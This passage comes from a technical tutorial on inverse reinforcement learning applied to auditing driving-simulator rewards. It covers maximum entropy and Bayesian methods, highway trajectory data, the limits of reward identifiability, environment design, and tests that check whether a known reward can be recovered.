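Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to a road map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments. Their data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers, and their 22 features counted miles on each kind of road and turns of each type. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. To save time, they computed Z by summing over only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' real ones, compared with 72.4% for a rule that always picks the fastest route.

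They also converted every cost into equivalent seconds of driving on an interstate highway at 65 miles an hour, so that anyone can check the weights against experience. For the taxi drivers, each additional road segment added a cost of 1.4 seconds, beyond the costs of the road and any turns. Researchers at Google have since scaled inverse reinforcement learning to the Google Maps road network.

### When outcomes are uncertain

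A driver in traffic does not fully control what happens next. Ziebart and colleagues accounted for chance by multiplying each trajectory's probability by the probability of its chance events, and justified this with an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) derives the formula rigorously. The formula describes the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated features while staying as close as possible to the environment's randomness.

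The formula favours gambles, so it can be an unrealistic model of drivers even though its derivation is sound. It weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that may follow. Suppose taking a gap in traffic leads to a reward of 2 or −2 with equal chances, and waiting leads to 0 for certain. The average reward is the same, but (e² + e⁻²)/2 is about 3.8, so the model predicts that drivers will take the gap almost four times as often as they wait. If real drivers take it half the time, fitting the model to their behaviour distorts the weights. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, averages over the outcomes before exponentiating, so it gives the two options equal probability. It is the safer choice where other road users are unpredictable.

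The software can also introduce errors. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published passes only approximate the expected features, which the original authors confirmed, and that most public implementations use the same passes. Fitting then stops at weights for which the demonstrations match the wrong averages. In Snoswell and colleagues' experiments, exact passes recovered rewards better. An analyst can test a program on a small problem with a known answer, such as the hundred drivers.

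### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far return one set of weights or, in Abbeel and Ng's case, a list of policies. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return a probability distribution over rewards. Besides the demonstrations and a model of the environment, the analyst supplies a prior, which is a distribution over rewards that expresses what seemed plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

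P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) × P(θ)

The posterior distribution over the weights usually has no formula, so a program draws samples from it. The program takes a small random step in the weights, works out the best policy under the new weights, and accepts or rejects the step according to how well the new weights explain the demonstrations and fit the prior. After many steps, the share of samples in each region of weights roughly matches that region's probability. The average of the samples can serve as a single estimate of the weights.

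With a flat prior and the data from the hundred drivers, the distribution centres on the maximum entropy weights, with standard deviations of roughly 0.26 for θ₁ and 0.41 for θ₂. The trade-off rate lies between about 1.4 and 2.6 with 95% probability. If a simulator's reward set the penalty for one hard braking equal to 2.5 units of speed gain, we could not conclude from this sample that its trade-off rate was wrong.

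A prior centred on the environment reward pulls the fitted weights towards that reward, and with few demonstrations it could hide a real difference. In an audit, the analyst should use a prior that does not favour the environment reward, or repeat the fit with several priors and report how much the rates change.

Ramachandran and Amir also use a different demonstrator model. In their model, the demonstrator chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward from taking it and behaving optimally afterwards. In a single choice among three manoeuvres, this is the same as the maximum entropy model. In the two-stage version it is not, because the value of staying in the faster lane now depends only on the best continuation, which is following. The chance to overtake adds nothing. The speed gain alone has to explain why 80% of drivers stay, so

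θ₁ = ln(80/20) = 1.39

θ₁ + θ₂ = ln(20/60) = −1.10, so θ₂ = −2.48

and a hard braking costs 1.8 units of speed gain. The drivers, the features and the choices are the same as before, and both models fit the data perfectly, yet the rates differ by about a tenth.

Ziebart and colleagues criticise the step-by-step model because it can give equally good routes different probabilities. If one of two roads out of a town later splits in two, and all three routes are equally good, the step-by-step model gives the unsplit route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each a third. This is a real objection when the split is an accident of how somebody drew the map, but a driver who decides at each junction might well choose as the step-by-step model predicts. On the taxi data, maximum entropy did significantly better on every measure, including the probability it gave to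 the drivers' real routes. However, its lead in matching routes was small. The best routes under the step-by-step model's weights matched 77.7% of the drivers' distance, about one percentage point less than maximum entropy's. Matching routes well is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, and an audit should report the rates under both models.

### Sampled trajectories on a real highway

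Real cars can steer and accelerate by any amount, so there are infinitely many trajectories and no table of states to sweep through. A common solution is to generate a limited number of candidate trajectories for each situation and compute Z by summing over those. Huang and colleagues did this with the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) dataset, using recordings of nearly 3,000 vehicles on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 during fifteen minutes of a morning rush hour.

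The reward has eight features. One is speed, and three measure discomfort: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Two measure the risk from the cars in front and behind as e^(−h), where h is the time gap in seconds, so the risk is 0.37 at one second and 0.14 at two. Another records collisions, and the last adds up how hard other drivers have to brake because of the car's actions.

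For each five-second clip, the program generates about 30 smooth paths. Each path ends in the car's current lane or a neighbouring one, at a speed between 5 m/s below and 5 m/s above its current speed, in steps of 1 m/s. A simulator plays out each path while the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements. If the new path leaves one of those cars too little room, a standard car-following formula takes control of that car and slows it down. The program computes the features of every path once and stores them. Fitting is then the same calculation as for the hundred drivers, but with 30 options instead of three and a penalty on large weights.

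Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by taking the three most probable paths under the fitted model and finding how far the closest one ended from the driver's actual endpoint.

| Model | Average error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard car-following and lane-change formulas | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

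The comparison favours the fitted weights in two ways. First, the standard formulas and the constant-speed model make one prediction each, while the fitted models are allowed three. Second, Huang and colleagues cut each driver's recording of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 five-second clips, which must overlap because they total 250 seconds. A driver's 15 test clips therefore share much of their driving with the 35 used for fitting. This overlap helps the separate weights most and may explain part of their lead over the common set.

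None of the drivers crashed, but some of the generated paths include collisions, so the gradient for the collision weight is zero minus a positive number at every step. The weight keeps falling until the penalty on large weights stops it, and its final value depends mostly on how strong that penalty is. Huang and colleagues fixed the weight at −10 because that gave better predictions than fitting it. This is reasonable for prediction, but the −10 doesn't measure how much the drivers dislike crashing, and comparing it with a simulator's collision weight would only compare two numbers that engineers chose. The same problem arises with any event that demonstrators always avoid, because their behaviour shows that the penalty for the event is large but can at best put a lower limit on it.

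The weights also depend on which candidate paths the program generates. Suppose that, for the hundred drivers, it generates two nearly identical slow-lane paths and only one of each other kind. This doubles the odds of the slow lane against each of the other manoeuvres, so at the original weights the model now predicts that 33% of drivers will be there. To get back to 20%, the fit raises θ₁ to ln 6 = 1.79 and lowers θ₂ to −2.89, so a hard braking offsets 1.6 units of speed gain instead of 2, even though the drivers' behaviour hasn't changed. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each candidate's contribution by the probability of generating it. An analyst who doesn't use it should at least check that the trade-off rates stay about the same when the program generates twice as many candidates or spaces them differently.

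The simulator used to generate the candidates matters for the same reason. When Huang and colleagues stopped the surrounding cars from reacting, the fit to the training clips improved slightly, but the common weights' error on the test clips rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. They attribute the larger error to the many paths that a driver could really have taken but that ended in simulated crashes because the other cars didn't make room. The model then gave these paths almost no probability, so the weights no longer had to account for the driver's decision not to take them.

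The fitted reward ranks five-second paths generated by the program, and the paper leaves open whether it would work as an ordinary reward for training an agent. Each driver's recorded path was also replaced with a smooth curve, because the jerk in the noisy original could not match that of the generated candidates. The weight on jerk therefore reflects the smoothed paths rather than the recorded driving. Before comparing these weights with an environment reward, the analyst should compute that reward on the same candidates and see how well it predicts the drivers' choices.

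### Neural and adversarial methods

All of these methods need somebody to choose the features. A neural network can instead learn a reward directly from the raw state, including combinations of quantities that nobody thought to list. Many such methods are adversarial: one part of the program adjusts the reward so that the expert outscores the current policy by as much as possible, and the other retrains the policy to close the gap. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how unstable this training can be and offers an alternative called PIRO, which returns to maximising the probability of the demonstrations and limits how much the reward can change in each update. With a linear reward, the main part of PIRO's gradient is again the demonstrated features minus the expected ones.

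From a single demonstration of a simulated four-legged robot, PIRO learned a policy that earned 5,967 points under the robot's written reward, compared with the expert's 5,926. It did much worse on a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, earning 254 points against the expert's 1,063. Chen, Zou and colleagues present these scores as evidence of "reward recovery", but the scores measure only how well the policy behaves, and Abbeel and Ng's method can produce the right behaviour from meaningless weights. A better test is their 7-by-7 grid, where they compared the learned reward with the true one square by square and found the two highly consistent. For that test, they restricted the reward to depend on the state alone, which removes some of the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping.

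The main drawback for an audit is that a network has no weight labelled "hard braking" to compare with the simulator's. The analyst can still compare the two rewards' scores for the same trajectories, but can't tell from a disagreement which term is responsible. Some newer systems have no separate reward to examine. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in robotics towards single models that map sensor readings straight to actions. Researchers still use linear rewards when they want a result they can interpret, as in Bondade's (2026) typing study.

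A network is still useful for checking the feature list. If it predicts new behaviour much better than the linear fit, the demonstrators were probably responding to something the listed features miss, and the analyst should look for it before interpreting the weights. If the two predict equally well, the analyst loses little by using the linear fit, at least in the recorded situations.

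## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even unlimited recordings would leave some questions about a driver's reward open, because rewards that predict the same behaviour in every recorded situation fit the data equally well. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data would determine the reward. It matters in an audit because, if the recordings could not have determined the driver's weight, a gap between the fitted weight and the environment's weight is not evidence that the driver's weight differs from the environment's.

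### Scale and constants

Under Boltzmann choice, the log-odds of one option over another equal β times the difference in their rewards, where β measures how strongly the demonstrator favours higher-reward options. The fits so far have set β to 1, but behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights. The hundred drivers' choices therefore fit weights of 0.4 for speed gain and −0.8 for hard braking with a β of 2.75 just as well as the fitted weights of 1.10 and −2.20 with a β of 1.

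Suppose a second group of drivers follows 82% of the time and chooses each of the other two manoeuvres 9% of the time. Their fitted weights are 2.20 and −4.39, twice the first group's. They may care twice as much about everything, or they may choose more consistently. The trade-off rate is 2 in both groups, so an audit should compare rates and ignore the overall size of the weights.

Adding the same number to the reward of all three manoeuvres also leaves the choice unchanged, because only differences in reward affect it. Over a longer drive, a constant added at every step cancels out if all possible trajectories have the same length, but not if a crash can end the drive early, as in highway-env.

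### Potential shaping

A less obvious change is to give every state s a potential Φ(s), which is a number, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Engineers use it to speed up training, since a potential that rises towards the goal gives the program earlier feedback about which way to go.

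The proof is short, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, lays it out. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

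Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the original equation with the shaped reward in place of r and Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). The best action stays the best, and the differences between action values stay the same, so Boltzmann choice probabilities don't change either.

In the two-stage version of the running example, adding 5 to the reward for staying in the faster lane and subtracting 5 from the reward for whichever manoeuvre comes next is potential shaping. This leaves the drivers' behaviour unchanged, but an analyst who looked only at the first-stage rewards would think that the drivers strongly prefer the faster lane.

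Bonuses that don't come from a potential can greatly change behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point. Ng and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, positive scaling and potential shaping are the only changes to the reward that are sure to preserve the optimal policy.

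A linear reward with fixed features rules out most shaping, because the weights can produce shaping only if some combination of features adds up to the change in a potential. This happens, for example, when every recording runs from the same start to the same destination, since the metres driven each second always add up to the length of the route. With no discounting, the speed weight then has no effect on behaviour and could take any value. The drivers' wish to arrive sooner would have to show up in the weight on time. Recordings that all last 40 seconds do not have this problem, because faster drivers cover more distance.

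### Demonstrators who always choose the best option

If all hundred drivers followed the slower car because following was exactly optimal, the recordings would show which manoeuvre was best but not by how much. As with Ng and Russell's method, any trade-off rate above 1 would fit, and so would weights of zero. Because zero weights always fit, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) treats finding one reward that fits as trivial and aims to find every reward that does.

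By contrast, Boltzmann drivers reveal more because they sometimes choose second best. The 20 who overtake show how close the reward for overtaking came to the reward for following. This inference assumes that the rate of second-best choices reflects differences in reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise finds that identifying a reward up to potential shaping depends on entropy regularisation, the assumption behind maximum entropy models of the demonstrator. If real drivers overtake by mistake for reasons unrelated to reward, the fit will still return a precise but wrong trade-off rate.

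| Change to the reward | Boltzmann demonstrator | Exactly optimal demonstrator | Possible with fixed linear features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all weights by a positive number | hidden, unless β is known | hidden | always |
| Add a constant to every step | hidden if all trajectories have the same length | same | only if some combination of features is constant |
| Potential shaping | hidden | hidden | only if some combination of features adds up to the change in a potential |
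| Make a rejected option somewhat worse | visible | hidden | yes, if changing the weights can do it without making another option best |

### Features that the recordings do not exercise

If the road has a solid line, nobody can overtake. Under Boltzmann choice, the ratio of following to taking the slow lane stays at three to one, so 75 of the hundred drivers follow and 25 take the slow lane. The weight on speed gain is still ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Neither remaining manoeuvre involves hard braking, so θ₂ doesn't affect the choice probabilities and can take any value.

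The program will still print a number for θ₂. With a penalty on large weights, it prints 0, which an analyst might read as evidence that these drivers don't mind braking hard. Without a penalty, it prints whatever value the search started from. Neither number is evidence of the drivers' preferences, and more recordings from the same road would not change that.

Before interpreting the weights, the analyst can find those that the demonstrations leave undetermined by calculating how much each feature varies among the options that the fitted model predicts. The variance of hard braking is 0.16 on the original road and zero on the road with the solid line. Checking features one at a time misses combinations that don't vary, such as the difference between two identical features, so the analyst should also look for eigenvalues near zero in the features' covariance matrix. The weights can change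 along the corresponding eigenvectors with almost no effect on the fit.

### Events that nobody chooses

When candidate trajectories include collisions but demonstrators never choose them, the fitted collision weight keeps falling until something other than the data stops it, as it did with the recordings from US Highway 101. The running example shows how much the data do reveal about this weight. Suppose the original road allows a fourth manoeuvre, overtaking into a gap that is too small. It brings the same speed gain and hard braking as ordinary overtaking, plus a collision, and none of the hundred drivers chooses it. If θ₃ is the weight on a collision and the other weights stay at their fitted values, the model gives this manoeuvre a probability of e^θ₃ / (5 + e^θ₃).

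Lowering θ₃ always improves the fit, but the gains soon become tiny. Lowering θ₃ from 0 to −4 raises the log-probability of the data by 17.9, while lowering it from −4 all the way to minus infinity adds only 0.4. The reported weight therefore depends on what stops the search:

| What limits the weight | Reported collision weight |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1 × θ₃² | −3.4 |
| Penalty of 0.01 × θ₃² | −5.2 |
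| Penalty of 0.001 × θ₃² | −7.2 |
| Flat prior from −10 to 0, posterior average | −6.7 |
| Flat prior from −20 to 0, posterior average | −11.7 |

The data do set a lower limit on how bad the drivers consider a collision. If θ₃ were −1.9, each driver would have a 3% chance of colliding, and there would be a 5% chance that none of the hundred did. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the drivers treat a collision as at least as bad as losing 1.7 units of speed gain. With 10,000 drivers and no collisions, the limit rises to 5.9 units. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of drivers, so ordinary recordings will never show how bad people think a crash is. An environment's collision penalty differs from the drivers' own if it is below the limit, but the recordings cannot show whether a penalty above the limit is too large or too small.

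### What the theorems guarantee

Three papers work out what unlimited data would determine when the reward can be any function of state and action, or also of the next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model for ever in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The analyst knows the environment, the discount factor γ, the sharpness β and the exact probability π(a | s) of each action. Their first theorem gives every reward that fits:

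r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here v can be any function of the state, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward, with v as its value function. The difficulty is that a driver may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to, and the action's probability depends only on the two combined.

Counting unknowns also shows that the policy does not fully determine the reward. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards to find, one for each state-action pair. The five action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom. A linear reward with eight features has only eight unknowns, so the ambiguity usually disappears, but only because the analyst has assumed that those features are the right ones.

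Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more hopeful result under different conditions. Their demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model for a fixed number of steps, from a single starting state, in a deterministic environment. Its behaviour always determines the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant. Whether it also determines the reward of each step depends on the layout of the environment. If the demonstrator can get from any state and action to any other, and the number of steps is large enough, its behaviour determines the reward of each step if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop.

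A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step breaks this condition, because it can return to its starting square only after an even number of steps. Suppose we add 1 to the reward of every white square and subtract 1 from every black one. Without discounting, this changes the total reward by the same amount for all trajectories with the same start and length, so the robot's behaviour stays the same. The ambiguity disappears if the robot may also stand still. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let it stay put.

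The two results are compatible because of the deadline. Only the immediate reward matters with one step left, but the next state also matters with two, so an analyst can use the change in behaviour as time runs out to distinguish immediate rewards from later ones. Recordings of ordinary traffic don't show this change, even when cut into clips of equal length, because the drivers don't know when a clip will end.

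Randomness in the environment can leave the reward undetermined. Kim and colleagues describe an agent whose next state is completely random, whatever it does. The agent behaves the same way whether or not one of the states carries an extra reward of 10.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also allows the reward to depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose one risky overtaking manoeuvre in a hundred ends in a crash. A penalty of 10 for each crash then averages 0.1 per risky manoeuvre, so it leads to the same choices as a penalty of 0.1 for each risky manoeuvre. If better brakes reduce the risk to one in a thousand, the two are no longer equivalent, because the crash penalty now averages 0.01 per manoeuvre while the other is still 0.1.

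Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy policies provably determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the rewards of different next states that leave their average the same. Recorded trajectories also leave the reward of unreachable transitions undetermined. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, many more rewards fit its behaviour, because we can choose a new value for every state and make each rejected action fall short of that value by any amount.

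Skalse and colleagues also treat data as good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits them gives the same answer. Demonstrations from one environment usually pass this test when the purpose is to find the best policy in that environment. An audit needs more information if it compares weights one by one, or if its reward will later train cars in another simulator. Skalse and colleagues show that, if the reward can depend freely on the next state, a reward learned in one environment can take any average value in another for every action whose consequences differ there.

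All these theorems assume unlimited data and a correct demonstrator model. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and proves how accurately a program can estimate it from limited data. Even a perfect estimate of the selected reward may be far from the demonstrator's reward.

### Changing the environment

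The most direct remedy is to watch the same people under different conditions. Suppose that moving to the faster lane brings reward a immediately and reward b one step later, and that these are the only differences from staying put. If β is 1, the log-odds of moving are a + γb, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, many pairs of a and b give log-odds of 0.8. If the same pair gives log-odds of 0.4 when γ is 0.5, then b must be 1 and a must be −0.1. An experimenter can't easily change a person's discount factor, but delaying the second reward has a similar effect.

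The second theorem of Cao and colleagues generalises this. Two environments that share a reward but differ in discount factor or transition probabilities determine the reward up to a constant, provided that they differ enough. Formally, the equation

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

with the tilde marking the second environment, must have no solution for all states and actions in which both w and w̃ vary from state to state. When two environments are nearly alike, this condition may hold but small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. A slightly wetter road might satisfy the theorem and still be of little use.

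In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes a demonstrator in a series of tasks. Cao and colleagues report that Amin and Singh and their collaborators showed that the learner can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant, if the environments are suitably chosen. That setting assumes that the learner sees the demonstrator's full policy in each task, which would be infeasible in any real study.

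In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) instead use single demonstrations, with a program choosing the next environment. The program draws a sample of rewards that fit the demonstrations so far. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret across the sample. Regret is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for a given sampled reward. The next demonstration takes place in the environment where this minimum average regret is largest.

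In the running example, suppose speed gain has a weight of 1.1 and hard braking has a weight of either −0.2 or −2.2, with equal probability. On the road with the solid line, following is better under both rewards, so the regret is zero. Where overtaking is possible, overtaking is better by 0.9 under the first reward and following is better by 1.1 under the second. The lowest average regret there is 0.45, from following, so the program picks the road where overtaking is possible.

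Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze that contains three goals and some lava. An expert always walks to the nearest goal, so repeated demonstrations in one maze reveal only that goal. By moving the walls, the program located all three goals and most of the lava squares. Choosing mazes by regret also saves effort, because the program doesn't investigate parts of the reward that no sensible policy would encounter.

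*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee for linear rewards. Its program first requests demonstrations in every available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the weights, it calculates how sensitive each environment's optimal behaviour is to changes in the weights in each direction. It then requests the next demonstration where this sensitivity is greatest relative to what it has already learned. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the reward lost in any available environment shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are.

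In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the expert follows the entropy model with a known β, and departures from that model add a proportional error. Active choice can't reveal the weight of a feature that none of the available environments tests. For example, θ₂ stays unknown if every road in the set has a solid line.

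For an audit, these methods suit a driving simulator, where the analyst can change the traffic and ask the same people to drive again. With existing recordings, the analyst can only select different roads, hours or weather, and has to avoid treating different drivers on each road as if they were the same drivers under new conditions.

It may be easier to ask people to compare short pieces of trajectory, including single steps. Skalse and colleagues show that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition if people make Boltzmann errors with a known β. The errors help, as second-best choices do, because they are more frequent when two pieces are close in value. An analyst could use such comparisons to ask about collisions that no driver would demonstrate.

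### Reporting what remains

The feasible set contains every reward that fits the data under a given demonstrator model. An audit can check whether the environment reward is in this set. If all the drivers follow and the analyst assumes exact optimality, an environment reward with a trade-off rate of 2.5 is in the set and one with a rate of 0.8 is not. The drivers' behaviour is therefore no evidence against the reward with a rate of 2.5, even if a program returned a rate of 2.

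Feasible sets are hard to summarise because they are unbounded. Researchers often restrict each reward to between −1 and 1 and treat all values in that range as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that this apparently neutral choice favours some policies before any data arrive. Restricting the weights in the running example to that range has the same effect. Overtaking is optimal for 44% of the possible weights, the slow lane for another 44%, and following for only 12%.

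They instead choose the limits so that no policy is favoured at the start, and then take the centroid, or average, of the feasible rewards within those limits. They derive a formula for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations. The best policy under the centroid is a reasonable compromise when someone must act in a new environment without knowing which reward is right.

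A centroid is less useful as evidence about a trade-off rate, because it depends on the limits set on the weights. With both weights between −1 and 1, the simple average of the weights that make following optimal is 0.33 for speed gain and −0.67 for hard braking, a rate of 2. If the braking weight can go down to −3, the rate rises to 3.7. An audit that reports a centroid should also give the range of rates in the feasible set, which here starts at 1 and has no upper bound.

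A posterior distribution reflects both sampling error and missing information, but a reader can see this only by comparing it with the prior. On the road with the solid line, the posterior for θ₂ is identical to the prior if the prior treats the two weights as independent. Plotting the prior and posterior together makes this obvious, while an average and a standard deviation would hide it. The best quantities to plot are the trade-off rates, because the audit compares them.

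Bootstrap intervals are simpler to compute. The analyst draws a hundred drivers at random from the original hundred, allowing repeats, refits the weights, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. For the original three manoeuvres, the middle 95% of the resulting trade-off rates runs from roughly 1.4 to 2.6, much like the Bayesian interval. The analyst should draw whole drivers rather than individual clips, because clips from the same driver resemble one another and drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow.

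The bootstrap can be badly misleading about weights that the data don't determine. None of the hundred drivers collided, so no resample contains a collision, and the penalty on large weights gives almost the same collision weight every time. On the road with the solid line, every resample returns a braking weight of exactly 0. The bootstrap intervals are therefore narrowest for the weights the drivers revealed least about. Refitting with a penalty ten times weaker and from different starting values shows which weights are undetermined, because they change while the well-determined rates stay nearly the same.

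## Testing the method on an agent whose reward is known

Before drawing conclusions about people, the analyst should run the whole method on an agent whose reward is known. The environment reward is the natural choice because the code defines it exactly. If the method cannot recover the weights in the code from an agent that pursues them, a difference between those weights and the human drivers' weights may come from an error in the method.

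### The recovery test

The test has five steps:

1. Take the reward exactly as the environment returns it, including any rescaling and the rules for ending an episode.
2. Compute or train an agent that pursues this reward.
3. Record the agent in the same situations as the people, with the same number of recordings.
4. Fit weights using the same features, program and settings as for the people.
5. Compare the fitted trade-off rates with the written ones.

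Suppose the simulator gives speed gain a weight of 1 and hard braking a weight of −2.5. An agent that follows Boltzmann choice under these weights overtakes 14% of the time, follows 63% of the time and takes the slow lane 23% of the time. A hundred choices in exactly these proportions give fitted weights of 1.01 and −2.51, so the fit recovers the trade-off rate of 2.5. If we instead sample a hundred choices at random and repeat the test many times, the middle 95% of the fitted rates runs from roughly 1.9 to 3.9. With 10,000 choices, it runs from 2.4 to 2.6.

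Chance has little effect on the large run, so any remaining error comes from a systematic problem, such as a bug, a missing term or the wrong units. The small run shows how far the fitted rate can differ from the true rate by chance alone. The hundred human drivers had a fitted rate of 2.0, and about one small run in thirteen gives a rate that low even though the agent's true rate is 2.5. The human data are therefore only weak evidence that the drivers' rate differs from the simulator's.

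After the analyst removes scale and shaping, the method passes if the rates from the large run closely match the written rates and those from the small runs scatter around the written rates. The recorded situations leave some weights undetermined, such as the braking weight on the road with the solid line. The method will not recover these weights even in the large run, so the analyst should leave them out of the comparison.

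Passing this test once is not enough, because a method can return the right answer for the wrong reason. Most trained agents always take the action with the highest estimated value. The greedy version of our agent follows every time. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared weights, the maximum entropy fit then returns a rate of 2.1, and it would return the same rate if the written rate were 1.2 or 10. Recording the agent while it still explores doesn't help. If the agent chooses at random 30% of the time, it follows 80% of the time and takes each other manoeuvre 10% of the time, and the fit returns a rate of exactly 2 for any written rate above 1.

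An analyst whose simulator happened to have a rate of 2 would think the test had gone perfectly. Changing the written rate to 5 and repeating the test would expose the problem, because the fitted rate would stay at 2.

The first test should use an agent computed directly from the demonstrator model. If the method fails on that agent, the fault lies in the program, the features or the data. If the method works on that agent but fails on a trained one, the analyst should check the training and the rule the trained agent uses to choose actions.

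### Recovering a reward that changes over time

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested recovery on a harder problem, in which the reward changes during the episode. Their agent spends 50 steps on a five-by-five grid. It might explore at first, then head for a water square when it gets thirsty, and finally go home. The agent follows the maximum entropy model, so a formula from Cao and colleagues gives every reward that fits its policy. Having a separate reward at each step adds many more unknowns, and Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest reward that fits.

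In the first experiment, the reward switched five times. The program works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy throughout it, then starting a new one. Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches. They repeated the experiment with ten different reward functions. The agreement score in the table is 1 when the recovered intervals match the true ones and averages 0 for random guesses.

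| Data | Average number of switches found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The exact policy | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 trajectories | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 1,000,000 trajectories | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 1.1 | 0.39 |

Two hundred thousand trajectories give an average of 8,000 visits to each square at each step, yet the program missed about four of the five switches. This is partly because the method allows for wide errors in the estimated policy and then selects a reward with the fewest switches. With too little data, the reward therefore seems to change less often than it does. An analyst who ran the test only with the exact policy would have wrongly expected perfect results from this data.

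In the second experiment, the reward was a weighted sum of two features, one marking the home square and the other the water square. The weights drifted at random over the 50 steps. The program received neither the features nor the weights. It searched for rewards that fit the policy and could be built from a small number of features at every step.

Shehab and colleagues plot the true and recovered weights as curves and compare them qualitatively, without a table of values. They report that their method recovers the true features, while an earlier method for rewards that change over time gives a noisier approximation. But they gave the earlier method far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many.

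Before plotting the weights, they aligned the recovered features with the true ones and removed differences in shift and scale. This step uses knowledge of the true reward, but a close match is still meaningful because the step adjusts only a handful of numbers, while the two curves contain 100 values. Nobody could align the features this way if the reward were unknown, which is another reason for an audit to list its features in advance.

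They also tested the recovered reward in two new grids, one with barriers and one with squares that are hard to leave. They computed the best policy under each reward and measured how probable that policy made the trajectories of an agent with the true reward. In the grid with barriers, the log-likelihood was −1.252 for the recovered reward, −1.250 for the true reward and −1.355 for the earlier method's reward. Standard maximum entropy, which assumes a constant reward, scored −1.324 even with the true features and the exact original policy. Reusing the policy from the original grid scored −1.285, better than both the earlier method and standard maximum entropy, so a reward recovered under a wrong assumption about its form can predict behaviour worse than using no reward at all.

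### When the agent has not learned its reward

A trained agent may also fail the test because it never learned to maximise its reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool of that name, gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent learns by trial and error to cross a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight moves from the start and gives a reward of 10, while the two pits are four moves from the start and normally give −10. Entering the goal or a pit ends the episode. Every other move gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

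Suppose somebody changes the pit reward to +5. The values of the two routes from the start are

goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

pit: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 4.00

The goal is still the better choice, but in all ten training runs the agent learned to walk into a pit. The pits are near the starting point, and entering one ends the episode, so the agent kept finding them first and had little chance to learn about the goal. Jueng calls this an exploration failure.

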